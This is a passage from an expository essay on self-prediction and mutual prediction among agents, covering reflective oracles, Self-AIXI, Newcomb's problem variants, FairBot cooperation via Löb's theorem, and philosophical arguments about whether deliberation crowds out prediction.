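Finally, each player finds a best reply to these beliefs. A program with the oracle can calculate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but if two values are equal, it could compare digits forever without reaching a decision. The player avoids this by using the oracle to choose. The resulting strategy is optimal and belongs to the class, though it may randomise. A best reply that never randomises also exists, but it typically lies outside the class.

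#### The corrected proof

The 2016 paper concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know, and claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covered repeated games with known rules. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove the known-rules case. They supply a proof and drop the 2016 paper's requirement that each player know that the others also use Bayesian updating. They also cover games with more than two actions and games where players have different actions available.

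One obstacle was that estimates of a ratio of probabilities can go up and down, a problem that Levin's version of Solomonoff's predictor also has. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that contains its own text and queries the oracle about the probabilities it gave to earlier actions. The program can find these probabilities, which form the ratio's denominator, to any precision, so its estimates of the ratio only rise.

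### What the players learn

Wyeth and colleagues prove that players with these beliefs learn to play an approximate equilibrium in a repeated game where the payoffs are known and the players see each other's actions. For any margin ε, with probability 1, play eventually comes to closely resemble, and continues to closely resemble, a Nash equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players don't have to agree on an equilibrium beforehand or experiment at random. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up showing heads about half the time.

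Players who don't know the game can get stuck. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ada repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while Ben always shows heads. Ada wins two rounds in three. Ben could win every round by showing the opposite of Ada's next penny, and Ada could win every round by always showing heads. But each starts out believing that any departure from the present plan will very probably lead to losing forever. Neither ever tries one, so neither finds out that this is false, even though their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

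The remedy is Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a number of rounds before updating its beliefs and picking again. This makes players try actions they would otherwise avoid. If every player does this, the probability that any given player is within ε of a best reply approaches one. The result holds for any game that a program can simulate, and the players need not know at first that other players exist.

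This guarantee covers only situations that actually arise. In others, the players may forecast wrongly and choose poorly, because they never see evidence that would correct their forecasts.

### Why the earlier theorems do not apply

Nachbar's theorem requires any class that includes a randomising strategy to also include a definite strategy that the randomising might produce. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class breaks this condition. They number all the programs and define a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle whether program t is more likely than not to show heads, and then shows the opposite. Every definite strategy in the class has a number, and in the round with that number the new strategy shows the opposite side, so no definite strategy in the class can match it in every round.

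The strategy is itself a program, so it has a number, say 5,000. In round 5,000 it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite of the answer. This makes it the contrarian program again, so it shows each side with a probability of 50 per cent.

This also blocks Nachbar's evil-twin argument. Nachbar's proof handles a randomising strategy by taking a deterministic strategy it might produce and using that strategy's evil twin. Here, neither the deterministic strategy nor its twin has to be in the class, although the deterministic strategies that are in the class still have evil twins there.

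Foster and Young's theorem applies to payoffs with small random amounts added from a continuous range, so that an exact tie between heads and tails has zero probability. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players can't have such payoffs. The programs in the class can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the points of a continuous range can't, so most possible payoffs don't correspond to any program.

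They also argue that the oracle can create ties. When a program never produces an action, the oracle decides how to treat it, which slightly changes the players' forecasts. This lets the oracle make the adjustment that Ben could not make in the snack game, because its answers must be consistent for every program at once, including programs that contain both players' payoffs.

These replies show that the theorems are compatible, but they don't weaken Foster and Young's result for players without an oracle. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that a program can compute them is zero. But every payoff that can be written as a fraction is computable.

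### Agents that forecast themselves

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It predicts its surroundings by Solomonoff's method and chooses actions by searching through every possible future. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so none of those worlds contains an agent as powerful as AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this "a pretty fundamental flaw", because the real world can contain such agents.

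AIXI also doesn't forecast its own behaviour. It works out the best action for every situation it might reach. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 4¹⁰, or about a million, futures. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed an agent called Self-AIXI that replaces this search with self-prediction. Self-AIXI uses its past actions to forecast how it will behave later, then chooses the action that would be best now if that forecast were right. On average, this action is at least as good as the one it would have forecast for itself. The action is added to the agent's record of past actions, so later forecasts take the improvement into account.

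Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI on average, assuming two conditions that they don't prove. One is that Self-AIXI's own strategy is among those it considers when forecasting itself. The other, which they call being "sensible off-policy", limits how badly it can do after actions it doesn't usually take.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose an agent can take a safe path worth 6 or a path to a junction where one turn is worth 10 and the other 0. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to take either turn, it values the junction at 5 and takes the safe path. It would take the turn worth 10 if it reached the junction, but it never goes there, so it never corrects its forecast of itself.

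Wyeth and colleagues show how to meet the first condition but leave the second open. In their class, Self-AIXI can consider every strategy, including its own, without contradiction. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that Self-AIXI eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible performance without the second condition. They also introduce an agent that forecasts the reward that will follow each action without modeling its surroundings. That reward depends partly on what the agent will do later, and the agent occasionally acts at random. It too must have a correct forecast of its own rewards among its hypotheses, and the reflective oracle makes this possible only if the agent can break ties at random.

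#### Forecasting oneself and one's equals together

Because the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* forecast themselves and other agents together, an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
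| Betray | 5 | 1 |

Let s be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 3s on average, and betraying is worth s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent therefore cooperates if it is nearly certain that its copy will make the same choice.

Fallenstein and colleagues' players would betray, because they consider only what their action causes, and betraying gives a better result for any fixed probability that the other player cooperates. Decision theorists dispute whether an agent should also count its own choice as evidence of what the other player will do. But both kinds of agent may forecast each other correctly and still choose differently.

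Agents in this framework start out assigning higher probability to worlds with shorter descriptions, which makes similar agents more likely than unrelated ones. If an agent's program takes 10,000 bits to describe, describing two copies takes little more than 10,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 20,000.

The paper uses reflective oracles to give its agents a grain of truth, and proves that they end up close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are related to those of others. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always betrays never finds out whether its copy would have cooperated if it had. The paper also defines an equilibrium based on the agents' actual similarities, but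 the convergence theorem does not guarantee that they reach it.

### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities, even to within 1/3. If one could, a contrarian program could use it to estimate the probability that the oracle answers yes to "Is the probability that I output 1 greater than 1/2?" Without asking the oracle, the contrarian program would output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Since it never randomises, the oracle must always answer yes or always answer no to that question. The estimate would show which, and the program would do the opposite, so the oracle's answer would be wrong.

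But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that get arbitrarily close to the right value, though nobody can tell in general how close the latest estimate is. The halting problem is solvable in this weak sense. A program can run the target program, output "it never stops" while the target is running, and change its answer if the target stops. Its final answer is always right, but while the target is still running, nobody can tell in general whether the answer will change.

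The method searches through tables of provisional answers. At stage k it considers the first k questions and assigns each one a probability of yes that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs each program for at most k steps to check that the table breaks no rule, then tries to extend the table to the next question. If it can't, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each entry eventually settles because there are only finitely many tables at each stage, but the number of tables grows from 729 at stage 3 to more than 10³⁰ at stage 10.

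Players with such an oracle can compute more than ordinary programs can, but no more than machines with a halting oracle can. They can learn to forecast their equals, but not everything more powerful than they are. A machine with a halting oracle could calculate these players' forecasts as precisely as it liked and always do what they considered less likely.

All the players must also use the same oracle. Suppose Ada's oracle makes everyone in a corridor keep left and Ben's makes everyone keep right. Ada expects Ben to keep left, he expects her to keep right, and they collide. Playing repeatedly may not fix this, because Ben's strategy depends on his oracle and may not be in the class of strategies that Ada considers.

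Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for separate players. They speculate that it might reasonably model people with a common culture or the parts of a single mind. A shared oracle is easier to accept for self-prediction, because one agent can use the same oracle to forecast both itself and its surroundings.

#### Smaller oracles

If the set of questions is finite, one can find the right answers by solving an ordinary game. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this for any set of n questions, as long as the programs ask only questions from the set and no program asks more than B times. The game has n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, and any Nash equilibrium gives a reflective oracle's probabilities for those questions.

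For the contrarian program that asks once, this gives a game with three players. The main player can say "no" and receive 1/2, or say "yes" and receive 1 if the second player says "no" and nothing otherwise. The third player, through a variant of matching pennies, forces the second to say "yes" with the same probability as the main player. If that probability is x, saying "yes" earns the main player 1 − x on average. This equals 1/2 only when x is 1/2, which is the oracle's answer.

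A set of 100 questions with up to 10 calls each already needs 2,100 players. There is probably no efficient general method for finding an equilibrium of such a game. The set also can't cover a player who considers every possible strategy, because that would take infinitely many questions.

Programs can also approximate self-predicting agents without an oracle. Catt and colleagues compared a computable approximation of Self-AIXI with one of AIXI. The self-predicting program did better in three of the five test environments and equally well in the other two. This suggests that self-prediction can replace some planning in practice, but the tests measured only how well the programs acted, so they don't show how well the programs forecast agents as capable as themselves.

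## Newcomb's predictor and a chooser who can work out the forecast

Players who share a reflective oracle can forecast each other on equal terms. The predictor and chooser in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, are less equal. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take box B alone or both boxes. Before the choice, the predictor studied the chooser and put the million in box B only if it forecast that the chooser would take B alone. The chooser knows all this but can't see inside box B.

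| | Forecast: "B alone" | Forecast: "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so taking box A as well as box B adds $1,000 whatever B contains. The argument for taking B alone, as Newcomb would have done, is that people who do so usually find a million dollars there and people who take both usually don't. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who published the problem in 1969, noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is.

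The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If it is right with probability p whichever choice the chooser makes, the average winnings are

1,000,000p for B alone, and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) for both.

If the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, taking box B alone yields $750,000 on average and taking both boxes yields $251,000. Taking B alone has the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The predictor's advantage is that it knows something about how the chooser decides, while the chooser doesn't know the forecast.

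### Two games in one problem

The two arguments seem to apply different principles to the same situation. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that they describe two different games. If y is the choice and g is the forecast, there are two ways to break down the probability of each combination:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y) or P(y, g) = P(y | g) P(g).

In the game on the left, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the chooser sets only the probability of each choice. The chooser then does best by taking only box B. In the game on the right, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the chooser sets the probability of each choice independently of the forecast. The chooser then does best by taking both boxes.

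The two games are incompatible because one fixes the probability α that the forecast matches each choice, while the other makes the choice independent of the forecast. In the first game, box B is full with probability α when the chooser takes B alone, and 1 − α when the chooser takes both. If the choice doesn't depend on the forecast, these two probabilities must be equal, so α is one half, unless the chooser is certain to make one of the choices. Wolpert and Benford therefore think the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, since the conflict arises whether the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time or always.

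This explains why both arguments can seem valid, but a chooser still can't tell from it which game they are in. In another reading of the problem, which fits neither game neatly, the predictor examines how the chooser makes decisions, and that same process later produces the choice. The forecast and the choice then have a common cause, so the chooser can't set one independently of the other, even though the choice doesn't change the forecast.

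### Glass boxes

If box B is made of glass, the chooser can see whether it contains the million and so learns the forecast before acting. The chooser can now react to the forecast, and there are four possible policies:

| Policy | If B is full | If B is empty | Forecasts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B alone | B alone | B alone | "B alone" |
| Always both | Both | Both | "Both" |
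| Comply | B alone | Both | Either |
| Defy | Both | B alone | Neither |

A chooser who defies the forecast is another version of Ismael's box with two lights. When the box is empty, defying the forecast means taking only that box and giving up $1,000, so only someone who cares about more than the money would adopt this policy.

The predictor can become accurate again by instead predicting what this chooser would do on seeing a full box. It then puts the million in box B only if the chooser would take B alone. Each policy gives exactly one answer, shown in the table's second column. If the chooser is a program, the predictor can find the answer by running a copy of it and showing the copy a full box.

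Under this rule, a chooser who complies or who always takes box B alone finds the million in B and takes it. A chooser who always takes both boxes finds B empty and leaves with $1,000. The defiant chooser also finds B empty, takes only that box, and leaves with nothing. The predictor was right that this chooser would have taken both boxes if B had been full, but the forecast is never tested because B is empty.

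A conditional forecast avoids the problem because it describes the chooser's policy, which already includes every reaction to what the chooser might see. The method depends on the copy behaving as the original would. If the chooser can tell a trial from the real event, perhaps by checking a clock, it can take only box B in the trial and both boxes in the real event.

### A chooser who can run the predictor

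A chooser with enough computing power and a copy of the predictor's program and data can run the program to find out what the forecast was, even if the boxes are opaque. In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, now known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the chooser can do this but the predictor is too slow to run the chooser.

Being able to work out the forecast seems to hurt the chooser. Once it has done so, it treats the contents of box B as settled and takes both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more than taking B alone, whatever B contains. The predictor forecasts this and leaves box B empty, so the chooser gets $1,000. A slower chooser that couldn't work out the forecast might have taken B alone and received $1 million.

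A predictor can forecast the choice correctly even if it is slower than the chooser. For example, the chooser's program might spend a billion steps running the predictor and then take both boxes whatever the result. Anyone who reads the program can see that those steps don't affect the choice, so the predictor can skip them. In the table of policies, this chooser is one who always takes both boxes.

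Vladimir Slepnev stated the problem precisely using mathematical proofs, and *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares it with a case that turns out better. The programs use two systems of axioms: Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard system for set theory. ZFC is much stronger, and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true.

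In Slepnev's version, the chooser searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then repeats the search for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, in that order. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length for a proof of what the chooser will do. The chooser can search for long enough to trace everything the predictor does.

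1. If the predictor fills box B, the chooser can prove that it is full, and therefore that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. It takes both.
2. If the predictor leaves box B empty, the chooser can prove that taking both leads to $1,000, and finds no proof of anything better. It takes both.
3. ZFC has a short proof that the chooser takes both in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves box B empty.

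In the other case, the chooser and the predictor swap axioms. The chooser searches proofs in ZFC up to a certain length, while the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The chooser can prove that the predictor will forecast "B alone" if and only if the chooser takes B alone. It can therefore prove that taking B alone leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof that either action leads to $1,001,000, so it takes B alone. The predictor can trace the chooser's calculation, so it forecasts this correctly and fills the box.

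The first chooser works out the forecast and treats it as a fact that its own choice can't affect, while the second relies on a proof that the predictor will be right. A commenter on the post partly defends the first chooser. That chooser can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent, so as far as it can tell, the predictor might be unreliable, and taking both boxes is arguably reasonable.

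#### Deciding before the forecast is known

One remedy is for the powerful chooser to decide early. Suppose the predictor runs the chooser's program for a million steps and forecasts "both" if the program hasn't answered by then. A chooser that can run for a billion steps does better by choosing B alone after a thousand steps.

A chooser that always stopped early would do badly on problems where longer thought helps. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, another forum post, proposes deciding in two stages. The chooser uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The chooser first runs the inductor briefly and selects a policy for using whatever it learns later. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy.

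The predictor has time to reproduce the first stage, so it can forecast the policy. The chooser doesn't yet know the forecast at that stage, and it expects a predictor to fill box B for someone whose policy is to take only B. It therefore selects that policy and keeps to it even after working out the forecast.

The chooser may even be able to exploit a predictor that uses a cut-off. If the predictor fills box B whenever it gives "B alone" a probability of at least 95 per cent, the chooser can take B alone 95 per cent of the time and both boxes otherwise. This earns $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead fills box B in proportion to the probability, each extra percentage point adds $10,000 to box B and costs the chooser an average of $10 from box A. The chooser should then always take B alone.

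The post calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because the result depends on when the first stage ends. If it ends too early, the chooser's beliefs are still erratic, and if it ends too late, the chooser already knows the forecast and takes both boxes. The post offers no general rule for deciding when to end the first stage.

A chooser that searches for proofs may have no right moment to stop thinking. According to a companion post called *predictable exploration*, such a chooser would want to reason that if it stops now, the predictor can prove that it takes B alone, but if it goes on thinking, the predictor can't. The post describes it as very unlikely that the chooser could establish both claims at a single point in its search.

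Being predictable is worth a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, but a player whose next move is predictable loses every round of matching pennies. A reader of the second post suggests that a chooser should predictably select whichever policy suits the situation, even one that makes its moves hard to predict. The predictor could then foresee that the chooser will take only box B in Newcomb's problem and toss a coin in matching pennies, but not how the coin will land.

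#### Whether the problem is fair

For any method of choosing, someone can design a problem that defeats it, for example by fining everyone who uses it. Newcomb's original problem seems fair by comparison, because the forecast depends only on what the chooser does. A forum discussion titled *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* asks whether Drescher's version is still fair in this sense. A weak predictor may understand a simple program that takes only B but not a complicated one that does the same. The complicated program then finds the box empty because of how it made its choice.

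One contributor replies that the problem looks fair if the same chooser and predictor meet many times and the predictor learns from experience. Whatever the chooser's program looks like, the predictor will eventually recognise a consistent policy. The simplest learner of this kind expects the chooser to repeat the previous round's choice. Over many rounds, the average winnings are roughly as follows:

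| Behaviour | Average per round |
|---|---|
| Always B alone | $1,000,000 |
| Always both | $1,000 |
| B alone and both in turn | $500,500 |

The chooser who alternates makes every forecast wrong, but earns only half as much as the one who is always predictable. All three could work out each forecast in advance, and this does them no harm, because they can see that each choice determines the next forecast. Repetition also removes what made the original problem hard, because taking B alone becomes an ordinary investment in a reputation. A chooser who knows that a round is the last can take both boxes and gain $1,000.

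### Foresight in a game of Chicken

In Drescher's problem, the chooser is worse off for being able to work out the predictor's move. The political scientist Steven Brams described a similar disadvantage in the early 1980s, in his work on games against an omniscient opponent. His main example was Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The best outcome for each driver is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst is for both to go straight and crash. In this table, the first number is the outcome's value to one driver, Ada, and the second is its value to the other, Ben.

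| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ada swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ada goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ada can foresee Ben's move, and Ben knows it. If Ben swerves, Ada will foresee this and go straight, which leaves him with 2. If he goes straight, she will foresee this and swerve, because swerving gives her 2 and going straight would give her 1. So Ben goes straight and gets 4, while Ada gets 2.

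Without foresight, the game has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time and gets 2.5 on average. So Ada's foresight lowers her payoff by 0.5 and raises Ben's by 1.5. She would be better off if she could prove to him that she was driving without it.

Ada's ability hurts her because Ben knows about it. If he doesn't know and keeps swerving half the time, she gets 4 when he swerves and 2 when he doesn't, or 3 on average. The type of game also matters. In matching pennies, Ada wins every round if she can foresee Ben's move, even if he knows she can. In Chicken, he can use her foresight to make a threat that she is certain to take into account.

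### Programs that cooperate by proof

If both drivers could foresee each other, each forecast would depend on the other. Two programs that decide by running each other have this problem and never produce a move. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) found a way for two programs to forecast each other correctly without running each other. The programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's source code.

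Researchers already knew of a simple program that could cooperate safely in this setting. It cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and betrays it otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But if somebody adds a comment to one copy, or rewrites it in another programming language, the two programs betray each other.

Barasz and colleagues' alternative, FairBot, looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and betrays the opponent otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it.

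When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, as Slepnev first showed. This isn't obvious, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and it seems that neither can go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either expected the programs to betray each other or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

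#### The argument from Löb's theorem

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". Then the argument goes as follows:

1. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will, so □B → A and □A → B.
2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. It is easy to turn this into a proof of A and a proof of B.
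3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do: □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. The first three steps use only the programs' source code and elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P for some statement P, it can also prove P. Here P is "A and B", so Peano arithmetic can prove that both programs cooperate.
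6. Each program eventually finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

Löb's theorem shows that a system of axioms can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P" only when it can already prove P. One would expect it to be able to prove this for every P.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, much as a program can contain its own text. S means "If there is a proof of S, then P." Assume that the axioms prove □P → P. Now suppose there is a proof of S. Then there is a proof of □S → P, because that is what S means. There is also a proof of □S, since checking a proof is a mechanical procedure that the axioms can describe. Together these give a proof of P, so by the assumption, P is true. We have shown that if there is a proof of S, then P is true. This is what S means, so we have proved S. So there is a proof of S, and therefore P is true. This whole argument can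 be formalized using the axioms, so they prove P.

The argument uses only the rule each FairBot follows, so the FairBots don't have to wait for each other's output the way two programs that run each other do.

Mutual betrayal would also have been a fixed point, since each program would have been correct not to predict cooperation. The programs reach whichever of the two outcomes they try to prove. Suppose two programs each betray if they can prove that the other will betray, and otherwise cooperate. The same argument, with "betrays" in place of "cooperates", shows that they betray each other, even though they seem more likely to cooperate than the FairBots.

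FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could betray them at no risk. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can also prove, with slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent would betray a program that always betrays. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and betrays unconditional cooperators. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, or if one uses stronger axioms than the other.

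#### Searches with a limit

A search through all possible proofs never ends unless it succeeds, so no computer could run these programs as Barasz and colleagues define them. Critch studies a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters and betrays if it finds no suitable proof. If k is very small, two of these programs betray each other because no useful proof is that short. Critch proves that they cooperate for every k above some threshold.

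A single proof, of some fixed length N, shows that the programs cooperate for every limit above the threshold. To apply it to one particular limit k, the prover mainly has to write down the number k, which takes about log₂ k characters. The resulting proof has a length of roughly

2N + log₂ k + a constant.

When k is a million, log₂ k is only about 20. For large enough k, the proof is much shorter than the limit, so it fits within both searches.

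Critch proves that any two programs cooperate, even if their code and limits differ, as long as both limits are high enough and both programs are "fair". A fair program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, and it allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

The theorem doesn't make the search practical. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives more than 10¹⁴⁷ texts of 100 characters, and useful proofs are far longer. A real program would need a much better way to find the proof than trying every text.

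Critch compares the result with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, so that what one prints has no effect on the other. Even then, a FairBot would not do better by printing "betray" at the end. A program that did this would be a different program, and the other FairBot would have found no proof of cooperation and would have betrayed it. Each FairBot is therefore both predictor and chooser, and benefits from having its choice forecast before it makes it.

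#### Where proof fails

Searching for proofs doesn't enable FairBot to forecast a contrarian opponent. Suppose FairBot meets a program that betrays if it can prove that FairBot will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates, and that neither program has a limit on its search. If there were a proof that the contrarian program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate. The contrarian program could prove this too and would betray, so the original proof's conclusion would be false. If the axioms prove only true statements, there is no such proof, and FairBot betrays. The contrarian program then has no proof that FairBot will cooperate, so it cooperates. FairBot avoids a false forecast only because it can't prove that the contrarian program will cooperate.

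The strength of the axioms sets another limit. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs, each relying on stronger assumptions about the consistency of arithmetic than the one before. Any opponent whose moves depend only on what it can prove about other programs, and which betrays a program that always betrays, as FairBot and PrudentBot both do, achieves mutual cooperation with none of the programs beyond some point in the series.

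A program that tries to prove things about its own choice can also go wrong because of Löb's theorem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that can take either $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y." If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

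Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If there is a proof of P, the program finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The program's axioms can prove this, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove P. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5, which is the worse choice even though everything it has proved about itself is true.

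## A person who forecasts a choice while making it

The program that took $5 instead of $10 went wrong by proving things about its own choice before making it. Some philosophers think people should also not forecast their own choices while making them. Suppose Clara is deciding between red and white wine. A waiter who knows her may think there is a 70 per cent chance she will order white. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that Clara has no use for such a probability while she is deciding, because "deliberation crowds out prediction".

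In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) separates two versions of this thesis. In the weak version, people don't give a probability of 0 or 1 to any option they are choosing between. In the strong version, they don't give these options any probabilities at all.

### Working out a decision from its causes

An older debate was about knowledge, not probabilities. Oldenquist's encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction* (1967) sets out an argument that people can't work out their own decisions in advance from the causes. Suppose Clara knows every relevant law and every past event that could affect her. These events are enough to make her order white wine, and she predicts that she will. To know that she is right, she has to check that making this prediction won't lead her to order red. She checks, and it won't. But the result of the check is a new thought that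 could also affect her decision, so she has to check that too. Each check adds another possible cause, so she can never finish the calculation.

This is no evidence that decisions lack causes. Oldenquist points out that Clara could still fully explain her decision afterwards, and that someone on a distant planet could predict it without influencing her.

The regress also seems avoidable. Clara doesn't need a separate check for each new thought if a single fact covers them all. If red wine gives her migraines, and no thought about forecasts would make her risk one, she can learn this once and stop checking. The regress is an obstacle only when thinking about the forecast might change the choice. At the extreme, Clara might resolve to order whichever wine she doesn't expect to order. She would then be a contrarian device, and she couldn't keep her forecast secret from its target because she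 is the target. Few diners care about surprising themselves, but one who did would fit the general claim, considered in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), that free agents are not always predictable, even to someone who has full information about them and knows that they don't decide by chance.

The philosophers Stuart Hampshire, Carl Ginet and David Pears made a different argument, which doesn't involve causes. If Clara knows that she will order white, either she has already decided or she thinks the matter isn't up to her. Either way, she has nothing left to decide, so she can't know her decision before she makes it. Ginet concluded that decisions have no causes, because people could in principle know in advance about anything that has causes. Oldenquist notes that if the regress argument works, it undermines this last step, because a decision could have causes even though the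 person making it can't use them to predict it.

The usual reply is that people often do know what they will choose, from their habits and character. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives the example of being certain you will marry your partner, for the same reasons your best friend is certain. To answer the objection that you have already decided, Hieronymi adds a case in which the forecast comes from a friend who knows you well. The friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you believe the friend. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you only become more confident that your friend was right.

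According to Hieronymi, the argument that there is nothing left to decide confuses being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness that no decision of theirs can change, so there is no point in their deciding whether to fall ill. By contrast, you are certain of the adoption, but it will happen only if you decide on it. This seems a good answer to Hampshire, Ginet and Pears. But a friend's word rarely justifies complete certainty, so most forecasts of this kind are probabilities.

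### Bets on one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no probabilities for the acts they are choosing between. His argument relies on a standard way of measuring belief. If you would pay at most $90 for a bet that wins $200 if an event happens, your betting rate is 90/200, and your probability for the event is 45 per cent. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) trace this method to Frank Ramsey, who thought of all action as a kind of betting. Going to the station, for example, is a bet that the train will run.

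Suppose that a glass of red is worth $6 to Clara and a glass of white $10, after paying for the wine. Somebody then offers her one of two bets that she will order red:

| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain if she wins | Value of red with the bet | What Clara does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 2/3 | $5 | $11 | Buys the bet and orders red |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | $8 | Refuses the bet and orders white |

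Each bet's price is two thirds of its prize, so if the bets were about rain, Clara would buy both if she thought the chance of rain was above two thirds, and neither if she thought it was below. But when the bets are on her own order, she buys the larger and refuses the smaller. She considers only whether the net gain is more than $4, which is enough to make red the better choice, so we can't infer from her answers any probability that she will order red. The larger bet also changes her order from white to red.

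Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning requires Clara to be certain that she will order red if she buys the larger bet. If she had doubts, she might not risk $10 on it. But according to the weak version of the thesis, she can't be certain about an act she is still choosing, so an argument for the strong version should not depend on such certainty.

The argument doesn't need it. If Clara thinks she would probably buy the bet and then order red, the offer still raises the probability of red, so it can't measure what the probability was before. Rabinowicz accepts this, but concludes only that probabilities and betting rates can differ. Hájek (2016) illustrates the point in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* with a bet that pays a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is normally almost sure he will, but with so much at stake he would lie awake worrying. The bet would ruin his confidence,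 but this doesn't show that he had none before.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal Clara's probability without changing her motives. She promises to take part in a bet on red with a price of $3 and a prize of $10, but has no idea whether she will buy or sell it, so she has no new reason to order either wine. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will order red, she breaks even on average from either side. At a price of $4, she would lose an average of $1 as the buyer and gain $1 as the seller. If she judges the promise by the worse of the two sides, she agrees only when the price divided by the prize equals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain about which side they will take.

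### An option one is sure not to take

Levi's argument also involves bets, but starts from the weak version of the thesis. For Levi, if Clara is certain that she won't order red, red is not one of her options, even if she could physically order it. Levi (2007) then argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that giving probabilities to her options would make her certain in this way.

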